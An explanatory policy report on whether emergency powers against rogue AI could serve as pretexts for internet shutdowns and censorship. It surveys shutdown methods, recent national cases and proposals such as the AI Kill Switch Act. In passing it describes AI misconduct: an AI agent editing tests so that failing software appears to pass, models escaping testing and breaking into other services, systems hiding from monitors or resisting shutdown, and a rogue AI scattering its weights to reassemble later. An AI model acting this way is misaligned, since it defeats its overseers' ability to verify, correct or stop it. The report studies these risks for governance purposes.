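# Could emergency powers against rogue AI become pretexts for internet shutdowns and censorship?

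## Internet shutdowns, AI emergency powers and the claim that links them

On 13 January 2026, two days before a general election, Uganda's telecommunications regulator ordered every licensed mobile operator and internet provider to suspend public internet access from 6 p.m. that day. A week earlier, it had publicly said it would not do this. The country stayed offline for just over four days, according to the Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that keeps a public log of shutdowns.

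An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access, or of a communications platform, for a population or a place. The term covers full blackouts, slowing connections until they are useless, and platform blocks, in which a government makes named services such as WhatsApp or Facebook unreachable while the rest of the internet stays up. After Uganda's full shutdown, the regulator ordered a block on Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, citing public order. The Internet Society (2026) still listed that block as active more than five months later. Most shutdowns affect the government's own population, but a cross-border shutdown affects people in another country. In *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) and Zach Rosson of the digital rights group Access Now give the example of Russia and Ukraine, which have each shut off parts of the other's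 internet.

Marchant and Stremlau (2020) observe that advocacy organisations took the lead in defining internet shutdowns and tend to draw a sharp boundary around them. The best-known count, 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, comes from Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026). Access Now's technical guide, *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), treats a block on WhatsApp or Reddit as a shutdown because people use those services to talk to one another, but classes a block on Wikipedia or a newspaper as censorship because those sites mainly publish. A chatbot is not a channel between people either, so if a government cut its whole population off from ChatGPT, the block would probably be classed as censorship and left out of the shutdown count.

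### How a government cuts access

Governments usually shut down the internet by ordering providers to do it, according to a policy brief from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy. Providers obey because their permission to operate depends on it. Vodafone says in its *Annual Report 2026* (2026) that its operating licences oblige it to comply with shutdown orders when local law requires it, but that it refuses unlawful requests. It adds that some governments can block access without involving the provider.

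Uganda's letter covered mobile broadband, fibre, leased lines, microwave links and satellite services, and it stopped new SIM card sales and data roaming to neighbouring countries, according to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Press Release on the Suspension of Public Internet Access* (2026). Starlink, the satellite internet service, had already disabled its Ugandan accounts on 1 January at the regulator's request. A few services stayed up, including hospital systems, banking networks, tax platforms and the electoral commission's portal.

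The simplest way to shut down the internet is to switch off mobile data. Where few people can afford a fixed line, this amounts to a blackout for most of the population, as the UN human rights office (OHCHR) notes in *Internet shutdowns* (2022). Authorities can also limit the shutdown to a small area. On 23 July 2026, India's Home Ministry suspended mobile internet for eight hours near Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central New Delhi, according to Bilkul Online's *Home Ministry orders suspension of mobile internet services near Jantar Mantar* (2026).

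A government can cut off a whole country by having its networks withdraw their routes. Each network announces to the others which addresses they can reach through it, and if it withdraws the announcement, traffic from outside has no path in. Belson (2019), in *From Content Blocking to National Shutdowns*, explains that a state-controlled provider handling all of a country's international traffic can do this almost at once, but that it may take several hours in a country with many independent international links, because each provider has to withdraw its routes separately.

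Iran used a subtler version. On 8 January 2026, after nearly two weeks of selective blocking during anti-government protests, traffic into the country fell away within hours, according to the network analysis company Kentik's *Iran Goes Dark as Government Cuts Itself Off from Internet* (2026). But the authorities had withdrawn only the routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems, and had left most of the older IPv4 routes in place. Cloudflare (2026), which carries web traffic for many sites, inferred that Iran had filtered the traffic itself or admitted only approved users. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) explains that the state needed the old routes to give selected people and organisations access.

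An operator can block a platform without shutting down the whole network. It can tamper with the Domain Name System, the lookup service that turns a website's name into a numerical address, or it can inspect traffic and discard whatever is bound for the banned service. Throttling means deliberately slowing the connection. Forcing phones from 4G down to 2G cuts speeds to well under one megabit per second, and Belson notes that outsiders have trouble telling this from ordinary congestion.

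### What a rogue-AI emergency would be

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside anyone's control and against its developers' or operators' intentions. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a 2025 paper for the American research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI is distributed around the globe and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being or the continuity of government.

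Stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down the internet, or large parts of it, because copies of the AI would spread over networks and need them to act at a distance. AI models are software, and companies already run single models across several data centres. Vox explains in an article on Vermeer's work that, to avoid being switched off, a rogue system would quickly copy itself across the servers it could reach, so unplugging one machine would achieve little. Vermeer analyses a global internet shutdown alongside two other options, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and specialised AI tools, but he is not enthusiastic. He told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss such scenarios.

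An AI emergency power is legal authority to order restrictions on AI systems, computers or networks because officials judge an AI system dangerous. Existing proposals include two kinds of measures. Model-level measures target the AI system or its provider, for example by stopping the model or suspending its users. Network-level measures target connectivity, for example by isolating a region or a country from the internet. A network-level measure is an internet shutdown whatever its purpose, while a model-level measure leaves people connected but raises the question of censorship if they use the model to find information.

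### The claim, link by link

The fear that governments would use rogue-AI provisions to justify ordinary repression rests on five assumptions: a government has a political motive for cutting people off, outsiders cannot check the threat it cites, a rule gives it legal cover, it has the technical means to act, and international approval reduces the consequences it faces for acting.

Political motive is the best documented of these, and it does not depend on AI. York (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Digital Hopes, Real Power*, describes shutdowns as now a routine response by authorities to politically sensitive periods. V-Dem goes further in its brief, arguing that governments invoke national security when their real motive is frequently to control information and suppress dissent. The Delhi order fits this pattern because, according to Digi.no's *Reuters-kilder*,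 it came while student protests over exam irregularities were growing into a broader opposition movement. However, both York and V-Dem infer motive largely from timing, since governments do not announce it.

A claimed threat from rogue AI might be harder to check than other threats used to justify shutdowns. In 2025 Russian authorities justified large numbers of mobile internet cuts as a defence against drones. Access Now could object that many of the cuts fell in areas without drone attacks, because an attack happens in a particular place and people notice it. A rogue AI would have no such visible location. The evidence would sit in server logs and intelligence files, and even insiders might struggle with it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution of the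 attack emerged as a key need. A judge or journalist in the affected country would have far less evidence to work with. Uganda's regulator said that its decision followed a "strong recommendation" from a security committee, as allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reported, and a similar recommendation about an AI system would be even harder to dispute.

Legal cover means a rule that lets a government present a contested act as lawful at home or abroad. There is a precedent in telecommunications law, where some states have cited Articles 34 and 35 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications networks, as authority for shutdowns. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) responds that those articles apply only together with human rights law, and suggests that member states consider revising them. So governments do cite international texts when one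 is available. It is less clear how much they gain by doing so, and OHCHR also finds that they often state no legal basis at all.

Schneier writes that a country with one mobile provider or two cables to the outside world is easy to cut off, whereas a shutdown in the United States would be hard to enforce. Governments that habitually shut down the internet already have the technical means. A rogue-AI provision would affect technical capacity mainly by obliging other states to build shutdown systems that they now lack.

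The last link assumes that governments face international pressure over shutdowns, and they do face some. Schneier says international condemnation worked in Mauritius and South Sudan, and Björksten suggests that outside pressure may push governments towards less visible methods, such as throttling. If a treaty approved disconnection in advance, that pressure would be harder to apply. But Schneier's essay also weakens the whole claim. He lists major shutdowns in Afghanistan, Tanzania, Cameroon, Pakistan and Nigeria in the autumn of 2025, and authorities officially justified or acknowledged only one of them. Governments that offer no justification would gain little from a treaty that supplied one. New legal cover would probably matter most to governments that care how a shutdown looks because they answer to courts, donors or allies.

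### Pretext and mixed motives

A stated reason is a pretext if the government would have given the same order without it. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) quotes the Ugandan regulator citing online misinformation, electoral fraud and incitement to violence as reasons for the shutdown. Several facts suggest that the government would have ordered it even if none of these had been unusually common. Ugandan authorities had also disrupted the internet around the 2016 and 2021 elections. They restricted imports of Starlink equipment in December, weeks before the vote, and suspended a number of civil society organisations in the same days as the shutdown. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because a government that honestly expected violence might have prepared in much the same way.

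The method of a shutdown is also evidence of its purpose. Björksten points out that a government trying to stop the spread of pictures of unrest or of its own abuses may cut mobile data and leave voice calls and broadband alone. By the same reasoning, an order meant to contain copies of a rogue AI should reach data centres and the links between them before it reaches anyone's phone. If a government blocked messaging apps but left its data centres online, the measure would fit its stated aim badly. The government could reply that a rogue AI might work through people it deceives or recruits by message, and that reply would not be absurd.

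In many real cases, the threat exists and is also convenient for the government. Drones do attack Russia, but Access Now objects that they do not strictly need mobile internet and that many cuts came in places where no drones had. These objections count against the policy as a whole, but officials may still have given some orders, in places under attack, that they would not have given in peacetime. In a September 2026 press release, Vodafone called the security rationale for shutdowns "frequently overstated" but accepted that narrow, time-limited restrictions may be justified in exceptional circumstances. Operators have a financial interest in avoiding shutdowns. Uganda's two largest reportedly lost between $6.4 million and $6.7 million in data revenue over the four days. When motives are mixed, the pretext test has to be applied to each order separately. For a rogue-AI emergency, that would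 mean asking how far, and for how long, the danger alone would have led the government to go.

### Three possible results

A shutdown order is a pretext if the government would have issued it without any AI danger, but that does not show whether a rogue-AI provision caused the shutdown. To find that out, one has to ask what the government would have done without the provision. Suppose that Uganda's regulator cites an AI emergency to cut internet access for four days at the next election. If it would otherwise have cited misinformation and cut access for the same four days, the provision has only relabelled the shutdown. If a court or a donor would otherwise have deterred it, the provision has led to an additional shutdown. The order could be a pretext in either case.

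A provision could also make shutdowns longer or wider without making them more frequent. Length is already a growing problem. Access Now found 75 shutdowns still running at the start of 2026, up from 54 a year before, and *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that indefinite shutdowns are increasing each year. An AI emergency could prolong a shutdown because nobody could easily certify that the last copy of a program had gone, whereas a shutdown for school exams loses its reason once the exams are over. It could also widen a shutdown, since a system spread over many countries seems to call for disconnection in all of them.

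Relabelling a shutdown as a response to an AI emergency could weaken whatever remedy people have, even if the same people lose the same days of access. A judge can look at the posts that a government calls incitement and decide whether they justified a blackout, but may have no way to weigh a classified finding about an AI system.

### What different evidence can establish

No single kind of evidence covers all five links. Proposals and bills show which powers people want to create, and engineering studies show whether anyone could carry them out, but neither shows how a government would behave once it had them. Statutes and court rulings show what officials may lawfully do and whether judges stop them when they go further. Counts of shutdowns measure frequency and length but reveal little about motive, and they run low because authorities often deny or conceal what they have ordered. OHCHR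 also cautions that a low count does not prove freedom, because a state with thorough everyday censorship may never need a shutdown.

Case records come closest to testing whether a threat was a pretext, because they allow the stated threat to be compared with the timing, place and method of the shutdown. The nearest evidence on the effect of international approval is what governments did with earlier emergency mandates on other subjects. Negotiating records can identify the states that asked for a power to disconnect, but a state may never use a power it asked for, and the states that shut down the internet most may see no need to ask.

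## What rogue-AI proposals would let governments do

Most published proposals for stopping a rogue AI would have governments give orders to AI companies, and very few include orders to internet providers. One academic framework sets out when a state should cut networks, but it has no legal force. The only binding law among the main texts, the EU's AI Act, applies to the companies that supply AI models. For now, the main risk of a pretext comes from loose definitions of an emergency and from words such as "shutdown" that some authors don't explain.

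People in this debate usually speak of a kill switch, which *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines as a system that lets an organisation quickly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Such a switch can act at any layer of the hardware and software an AI service runs on, and the layer determines who loses access. A product from the software company Salesforce can halt one request, one session, one AI agent or a whole company's account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Cutting a region's network connections might stop the same agent, along with everything else people there do online.

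### A framework for cutting networks

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest account of when a state should cut networks. It considers only extreme cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It divides responses into three classes by severity. Class 0 measures stay within a single data centre and include monitoring the affected system more closely and isolating it. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure. Authorities might shut down groups of servers or whole cloud regions, disable autonomous robots, or disrupt networks, selectively or broadly. In Class 2, authorities shut down power and production, knowing that billions of people could lose medical care, food and water.

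The method also depends on whether the AI system is working against its controllers. If it is, Gruetzemacher recommends step-by-step escalation, with progressively higher officials authorising each step. For accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for anyone to follow, he prefers circuit breakers that trip automatically, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices collapse. A national circuit breaker could include network segmentation, which divides a network into parts that cannot reach one another. Globally, states would agree in advance how to decouple their infrastructure across borders. Segmentation or decoupling could amount to an internet shutdown, and a shutdown caused by decoupling could easily cross borders.

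Automatic triggers could make a pretext harder to create, because a minister cannot easily invent an emergency that has to meet a published technical threshold. But Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to default to disconnection if someone compromises them. A government could then cause a shutdown by tampering with the breaker, or order one itself and blame the breaker.

Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities use a class of measures once the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures themselves would cause. This proportionality test would require officials to estimate both quantities in the middle of a crisis. Class 2 also requires extremely high-confidence verification and the highest level of political authorisation, but he allows that some uncertainty may be tolerable for Class 1, where the network cuts begin. The framework does not cover detection and verification,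 and he argues that the response should still work when both are functioning poorly. This is sensible in a real emergency, since a fast-moving system might act before officials had proof. It also means that a government could follow the framework and still have little evidence to show to anyone who doubted the threat.

Gruetzemacher would keep each escalation step in place until verification confirms that the threat is gone. He writes that this might take a long time because a hostile AI could split its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across many people's phones and computers. A small program would monitor the news for signs that authorities were relaxing the restrictions, then reassemble the system. He writes that the surest remedy would be to leave some or all of the measures in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but keeping networks and consumer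 devices disconnected. He thinks governments would be unlikely to choose this, but a government that wanted an indefinite blackout could cite his technical argument for one.

He also wants states to stockpile food and harden supply chains so that leaders are more willing to authorise a needed shutdown. The same preparations would make a political shutdown less disruptive. Uganda's exemptions for hospitals and banks presumably made its election blackout easier for the state to sustain.

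The checks in this framework are political authorisation and technical verification rather than court orders. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not worked out the international side, and that acting against a system spread across borders would require either cooperation or violating other countries' sovereignty. He agrees with Vermeer that a complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult, but argues that authorities could disrupt a rogue AI without one.

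### International playbooks

In two articles for TIME magazine, Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, has called for a plan under the United Nations for AI emergencies. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, he models it on existing emergency rules, such as the regulations that let the World Health Organization declare a global health emergency and the treaties that oblige states to report nuclear accidents. Governments would agree on triggers and a severity scale, name a global coordinator, and list containment measures in advance, such as slowing high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Neither of these measures would disconnect a population. Truby also insists that extraordinary powers must be lawful, proportionate and open to review, especially where they affect digital networks.

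Truby defines an emergency as an event that threatens severe cross-border harm, exceeds any single country's capacity to cope, and leads officials to credibly suspect that AI played a part. The first two conditions would exclude most of the domestic troubles that governments cite for shutdowns. The third requires only suspicion because, Truby argues, an AI emergency would probably look at first like an ordinary outage or security failure, and proof might come late or never. A government could exploit this, because almost any serious outage can raise such a suspicion. The risk would depend largely on whether the coordinator could reject a government's claim of an emergency or could only help the state that made it.

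Truby's second article deals with a superintelligent system, meaning one more capable than any human team, that has escaped human control. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, a summary published by the Centre for International Law, where Truby works, lists "shutdown measures" as part of a UN-backed framework, along with warning signs, crisis triggers and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. The summary does not specify whether the measures would shut down a model, a data centre or a network. Governments that have cited the ITU's constitution as authority for internet shutdowns could cite an undefined phrase in a UN document for the same purpose.

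In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House says rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. It therefore wants states to draft agreements now and keep them ready. Negotiators would settle the scope and main obligations early but could leave difficult questions, including enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until the agreement entered into force. As a precedent, it cites a US-led draft on cutting hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, which was ready years before states adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

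At home, governments would prepare contingency powers that activate automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, impose "temporary operational restrictions" and alert other states. Chatham House proposes more safeguards than most authors in this field. It wants judicial limits and strict transparency, which it says would prevent misuse, and it would give national AI safety institutes a formal role as technical authorities in a crisis. An institute with access to the AI companies could tell a court whether the danger was real, if it was independent enough to contradict its own government. "Temporary operational restrictions" is vague in the same way as Truby's shutdown measures. It could mean pausing a model or isolating a network, and a legislature that copied it into law would have to specify which.

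Lawmakers who draft emergency powers in advance have time to add limits that they would omit in a panic. But if they postpone questions of enforcement and sovereignty, they may have to answer them during the emergency.

### Powers over models and chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would have states hold back the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades, until it could proceed safely. This is a standing restriction rather than an emergency power, so no official would need to declare a crisis to use it. Its authors admit that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the risk is smaller than on the current path. They also warn that verification could leak sensitive information. Such a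 treaty is more likely to be abused for close surveillance of people who use large amounts of computing power than for cutting off the general public, which would do little to enforce it.

Control over chips could be more abrupt. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Whoever issued the licences could stop a computation by refusing to renew one. The internet would stay up, but a licensing authority in one country might be able to stop computations in another.

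In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, argued that the UK government lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis and relied too heavily on voluntary commitments from companies (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). According to TIME, it wanted officials to be able to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to their AI models. Such a restriction would not affect messaging apps or news sites, so the risk would be censorship rather than an internet shutdown. The UK government has since rejected calls for an AI kill switch (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

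The EU already has binding powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that this duty depends on how one term, "serious incident", is defined. The Commission's powers over providers could remove a model from the EU market, but they don't authorize it to order a telecommunications company to disconnect anyone.

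### The AI Kill Switch Act: who and when

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) sets out an emergency power in full statutory language. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office published a text dated 13 July.

The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A system is covered if it took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, so the government could extend the bill's reach without a new vote in Congress. Systems that an organisation offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

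A telecommunications company does not fall under the bill merely because it carries an AI system's traffic. Some large cloud companies both sell AI and run extensive networks, but every action the bill names concerns the AI system or its users. The list is not exhaustive, however, because the Secretary may order any "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which "may include" those listed. An aggressive official might argue that this wording allows an order to isolate a cloud company's data centre. It would be much harder to justify an order against a mobile operator that sells no AI.

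The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would qualify if it happened outside structured testing:

- unintended conduct by the AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
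- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the deaths-or-damage test requires anyone to suffer harm. By contrast, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper that draws on Chinese emergency planning, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars of damage. The sabotage clause also doesn't specify who must be responsible, so if a company's own staff obstructed a shutdown instruction, their resistance might count as a covered incident and justify a further order.

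The bill defines "loss of control" unusually broadly, to cover any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, altering safety restrictions without authorisation and gaining access to its own model weights. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix failing software, the agent might edit the tests so that the software appears to pass. The agent has then arguably pursued an unintended goal, although the programmer can stop it with a keystroke. The bill could cover this case, but Gruetzemacher's definition would exclude it because nobody has lost the ability to regain control.

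A Secretary looking for a pretext would therefore rarely have to invent an incident, because a large AI service has millions of users and some system will probably have behaved in a way that fits the proposal's wording. The main restraint is that the response must be proportionate, which would make a full shutdown over a trivial fault difficult to defend.

### What an order could require

Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular users and shut the system down entirely. In writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated scheme that starts with milder steps, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

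A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and operating records, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm compliance. The government would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. After notice and a hearing, a company that violated the order provisions could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company at the bill's revenue threshold would owe a full year's AI revenue after 25 days, so few companies would risk defying an order while they contested it.

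A company could contest the order in two ways. One would be to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The company would have 48 hours to file, and the petition would not suspend the order. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could thus wait a week for an answer, so an AI restriction as short as Uganda's election blackout could end before the answer was due.

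A company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Federal courts can ordinarily suspend a government order while they review it, and the bill does not take that power away. But the bill gives no equivalent right to petition to a customer, newspaper or hospital that loses access, and a company that depends on government contracts might decide not to sue on their behalf.

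No clause sets an expiry date for the order, requires the Secretary to renew it, or requires officials to lift it when the danger passes. A company could argue that a restriction is no longer proportionate once the incident is over, but it would have to go back to the Secretary or the court to do so. Under an automatic time limit, the government would have to justify each extension.

The Secretary would have to send Congress a report identifying the company, the actions and the determination behind the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require its publication. Non-public information that a company submits would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws at every level of government. The exemption has an ordinary justification, because incident reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use, but it would also cover much of the evidence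 a journalist would need to check whether an incident had taken place.

### Clauses that could reach speech

The provision most open to use for censorship requires a company to be able to suspend "an account, user, or use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk. This can be a risk of violating the law or the company's terms of service, even if no rogue AI is involved.

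Terms of service forbid many lawful uses, and the company can change them at any time. The bill also doesn't define "use pattern." The phrase might cover a burst of automated requests that looks like an attack, which is probably what the drafters had in mind. It could equally cover everyone who asks a chatbot about a certain protest or translates leaflets in a certain language. Suspending the latter would restrict what people can read and write based on its subject, regardless of any connection to a dangerous machine.

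This provision requires companies to keep the ability to suspend users, and the Secretary can order them to use it only after a covered incident. But the text does not require the suspended user to have had any part in that incident. Suppose a model altered one of its safety settings during a customer's project, and the Secretary responded by ordering the company to suspend several activist groups' accounts for breaching the terms of service. The company could object that the order was far out of proportion to the incident, and it would probably have a good case, but the groups would depend on the company to make it.

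Other measures could affect speech less directly. Disabling "a capability" might mean removing a model's ability to write malicious code, or to search the news. Slowing access for all users would amount to throttling an AI service. These measures would not disconnect anyone from the internet, and many people could switch to a rival AI service unless an order covered that one too.

### The case for the bill and the case against

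Reps. Lieu and Moran argue that no law requires the developers of powerful AI systems to maintain a working off switch. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they point to an OpenAI model that escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A later article from the same office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), adds that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four services. This is a serious argument for having a technical means of shutting models down, but it is less clear that OpenAI would have needed a government order to use it.

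The sponsors also want a clear legal process. In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, which led to what Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) describes as a de facto global shutdown. The bill's consultation, report to Congress and court review would restrain officials more than an improvised order would. But the bill does not repeal the export power, so a government that found the bill's procedure inconvenient could still use export law.

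Supporters cite a poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a shutdown capability. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the question was about companies' ability to stop their systems, so the result doesn't show what voters think of the Secretary's power to suspend users. Lieu's office also presents the bill as a response to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the definition of a covered incident also includes concealment that harms nobody.

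Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. This is partly true of H.R. 9917. The bill names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the decision-maker, and its list of possible actions is fairly specific but open-ended. Its standard for when action is justified is the weakest part, because the same words cover a machine that kills ten people and a program that pursues the wrong goal for a minute.

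Other critics doubt that a kill switch would make anyone safer. An opinion piece in CyberScoop compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for investigators that the US government promoted in the 1990s, and argues that mandatory controls would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Hugging Face's chief executive, whose company was the victim of the OpenAI incident, called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not endorse the bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

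In the locked-out scenario, an order to a developer cannot reach copies on other people's computers, so officials may have to stop them another way. They might try to cut the electricity, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could lawfully do so quickly. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. Officials might instead try to cut the network, which the bill neither authorises nor limits. So the law that might look safest for connectivity could leave officials to improvise in the emergency its sponsors fear.

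California has not yet decided how it would shut down a rogue AI. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order asking researchers to develop a kill switch (Coffey, 2026, *Governor Newsom signs executive order for AI 'kill switch'*).

### How many texts authorise network cuts

Of seven proposals and laws that would let an authority stop or restrict AI systems, one includes network cuts. Two use wording that could be stretched to include them, and the other four act on models, chips or AI companies.

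| Text | What it would act on | Network cuts? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher's framework | Data centres, networks, robots, production and power | Yes, from Class 1 upwards | No |
| Truby's UN playbook | AI services and critical infrastructure, with "shutdown measures" undefined | Unclear | No |
| Chatham House's contingency powers | AI systems, with "temporary operational restrictions" undefined | Unclear | No |
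| Center for New American Security's chip licence | AI chips | No | No |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience's UK powers | AI companies and public access to their models | None reported | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | AI companies, their models and users | No express power | No, a bill |
| EU AI Act | Providers of AI models | No | Yes |

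## Who could carry out a disconnection: engineering studies and a crisis exercise

No government could reliably shut down the whole internet, but many can disconnect their own country within hours. States that already cut their networks would therefore find it easiest to use a treaty that allowed such cuts.

### Three routes to a global shutdown

Vermeer asks whether the United States could shut down the global internet alone and at short notice. He considers whether it could do so through the system that directs traffic between networks, the Domain Name System, or the cables and buildings where networks physically connect.

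A small group of backbone companies, called Tier 1 providers, can reach all of the internet's roughly 200,000 networks through free agreements with one another. If they all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But nobody publishes a list of these companies, most of them are probably based outside the United States, and the US government would have to control nearly all of them at the same time. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might automatically reverse it.

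Vermeer thinks the Domain Name System might be a more practical target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are all friendly to Washington. If all 13 servers went down, websites would keep working for a while because many other servers store copies of the records, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. But domain names exist for people's convenience. A capable AI could store the numerical addresses and connect without them, so disabling the system might cut off the public more completely than the AI.

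The physical route would target undersea cables and exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another. More than 1,000 exchange points operate around the world, but a handful carry a very large share of the traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most internet traffic. A complete disconnection would be much harder because large content companies have private links that bypass the public exchanges, satellites would still work, and thousands of people would have to pull cables at hundreds of sites. Vermeer calls it physically impossible on any timescale that would help against a rogue AI.

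Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise the search without the internet. Vermeer suggests using a shutdown as a supplement to specialised AI tools, to stop the rogue system from reinfecting machines the tools had already cleaned. He regards those tools as more promising than a shutdown but highly speculative.

His paper is a preliminary analysis based on published sources, and his pessimism depends partly on assuming an AI that might configure its own routes and do without domain names. A less capable system might rely on ordinary routes and names, so a partial cut might stop it. He also leaves out local measures such as dividing up a network, so his findings don't rule out the selective network disruption that Gruetzemacher assigns to Class 1.

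Because the United States could not do the job alone, Vermeer instead recommends that governments plan together for fast local, regional and national responses. If those responses included cutting networks, a "global" shutdown would be a set of national ones. Each government would order its own operators to disconnect, and some of those governments would have given such orders before, during elections.

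### Why a national shutdown is easier

A government can disconnect its own country if the licensed companies that carry traffic across its borders or to people's phones obey its orders. It doesn't need to overcome the redundancy of the whole internet. Uganda's regulator got companies to comply with a single letter. Belson's estimate that disconnecting a country with many independent links would take several hours implies that having more providers delays a shutdown but doesn't prevent it.

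A disconnection power generally seems most usable where governments already cut the internet, and least usable in open countries with many providers, but the number of providers is a poor guide on its own. India has several large private operators and an elected government, yet its Home Ministry could suspend mobile internet around a protest site in the capital. Russia also has many providers, and has built centralised control over their traffic. Both governments, like Uganda's, have an established way of giving orders that operators obey. A country without one might have few cables and still find a shutdown legally or politically difficult.

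Capacity also depends on what a government is trying to cut. The United States would find it hard to disconnect its own population, but it has unusual influence over other countries' connections. It is home to nine root server operators and to Loudoun County, Virginia, through which, by one estimate, 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed in 2016. Vermeer notes that Washington might isolate the country from the rest of the world if it could compel every American backbone company to withdraw its routes, but he considers getting them all to do so simultaneously a serious challenge.

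Disconnection is often easiest in states where it would do less to stop an AI. A poor country with two international cables probably has few data centres that could run a powerful model. Cutting it off would remove little computing power from a rogue system, but people there would lose their messages, news and mobile payments. China may be an important exception because it has both large data centres and state-owned operators.

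A small state could reply that it was protecting itself. If dangerous AI copies were spreading abroad, cutting the international links while leaving domestic traffic alone might keep them out, and would be a reasonable precaution in a real emergency. But a government would also choose to cut those links if it wanted to keep footage of its own abuses from reaching foreign journalists.

The gap between states might narrow if a treaty obliged more of them to build shutdown systems. Vermeer writes that a robust physical shutdown is probably infeasible without significantly restructuring the internet to allow prompt disconnection, which would probably mean fitting exchange points with switches.

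### When one country's outage reaches another

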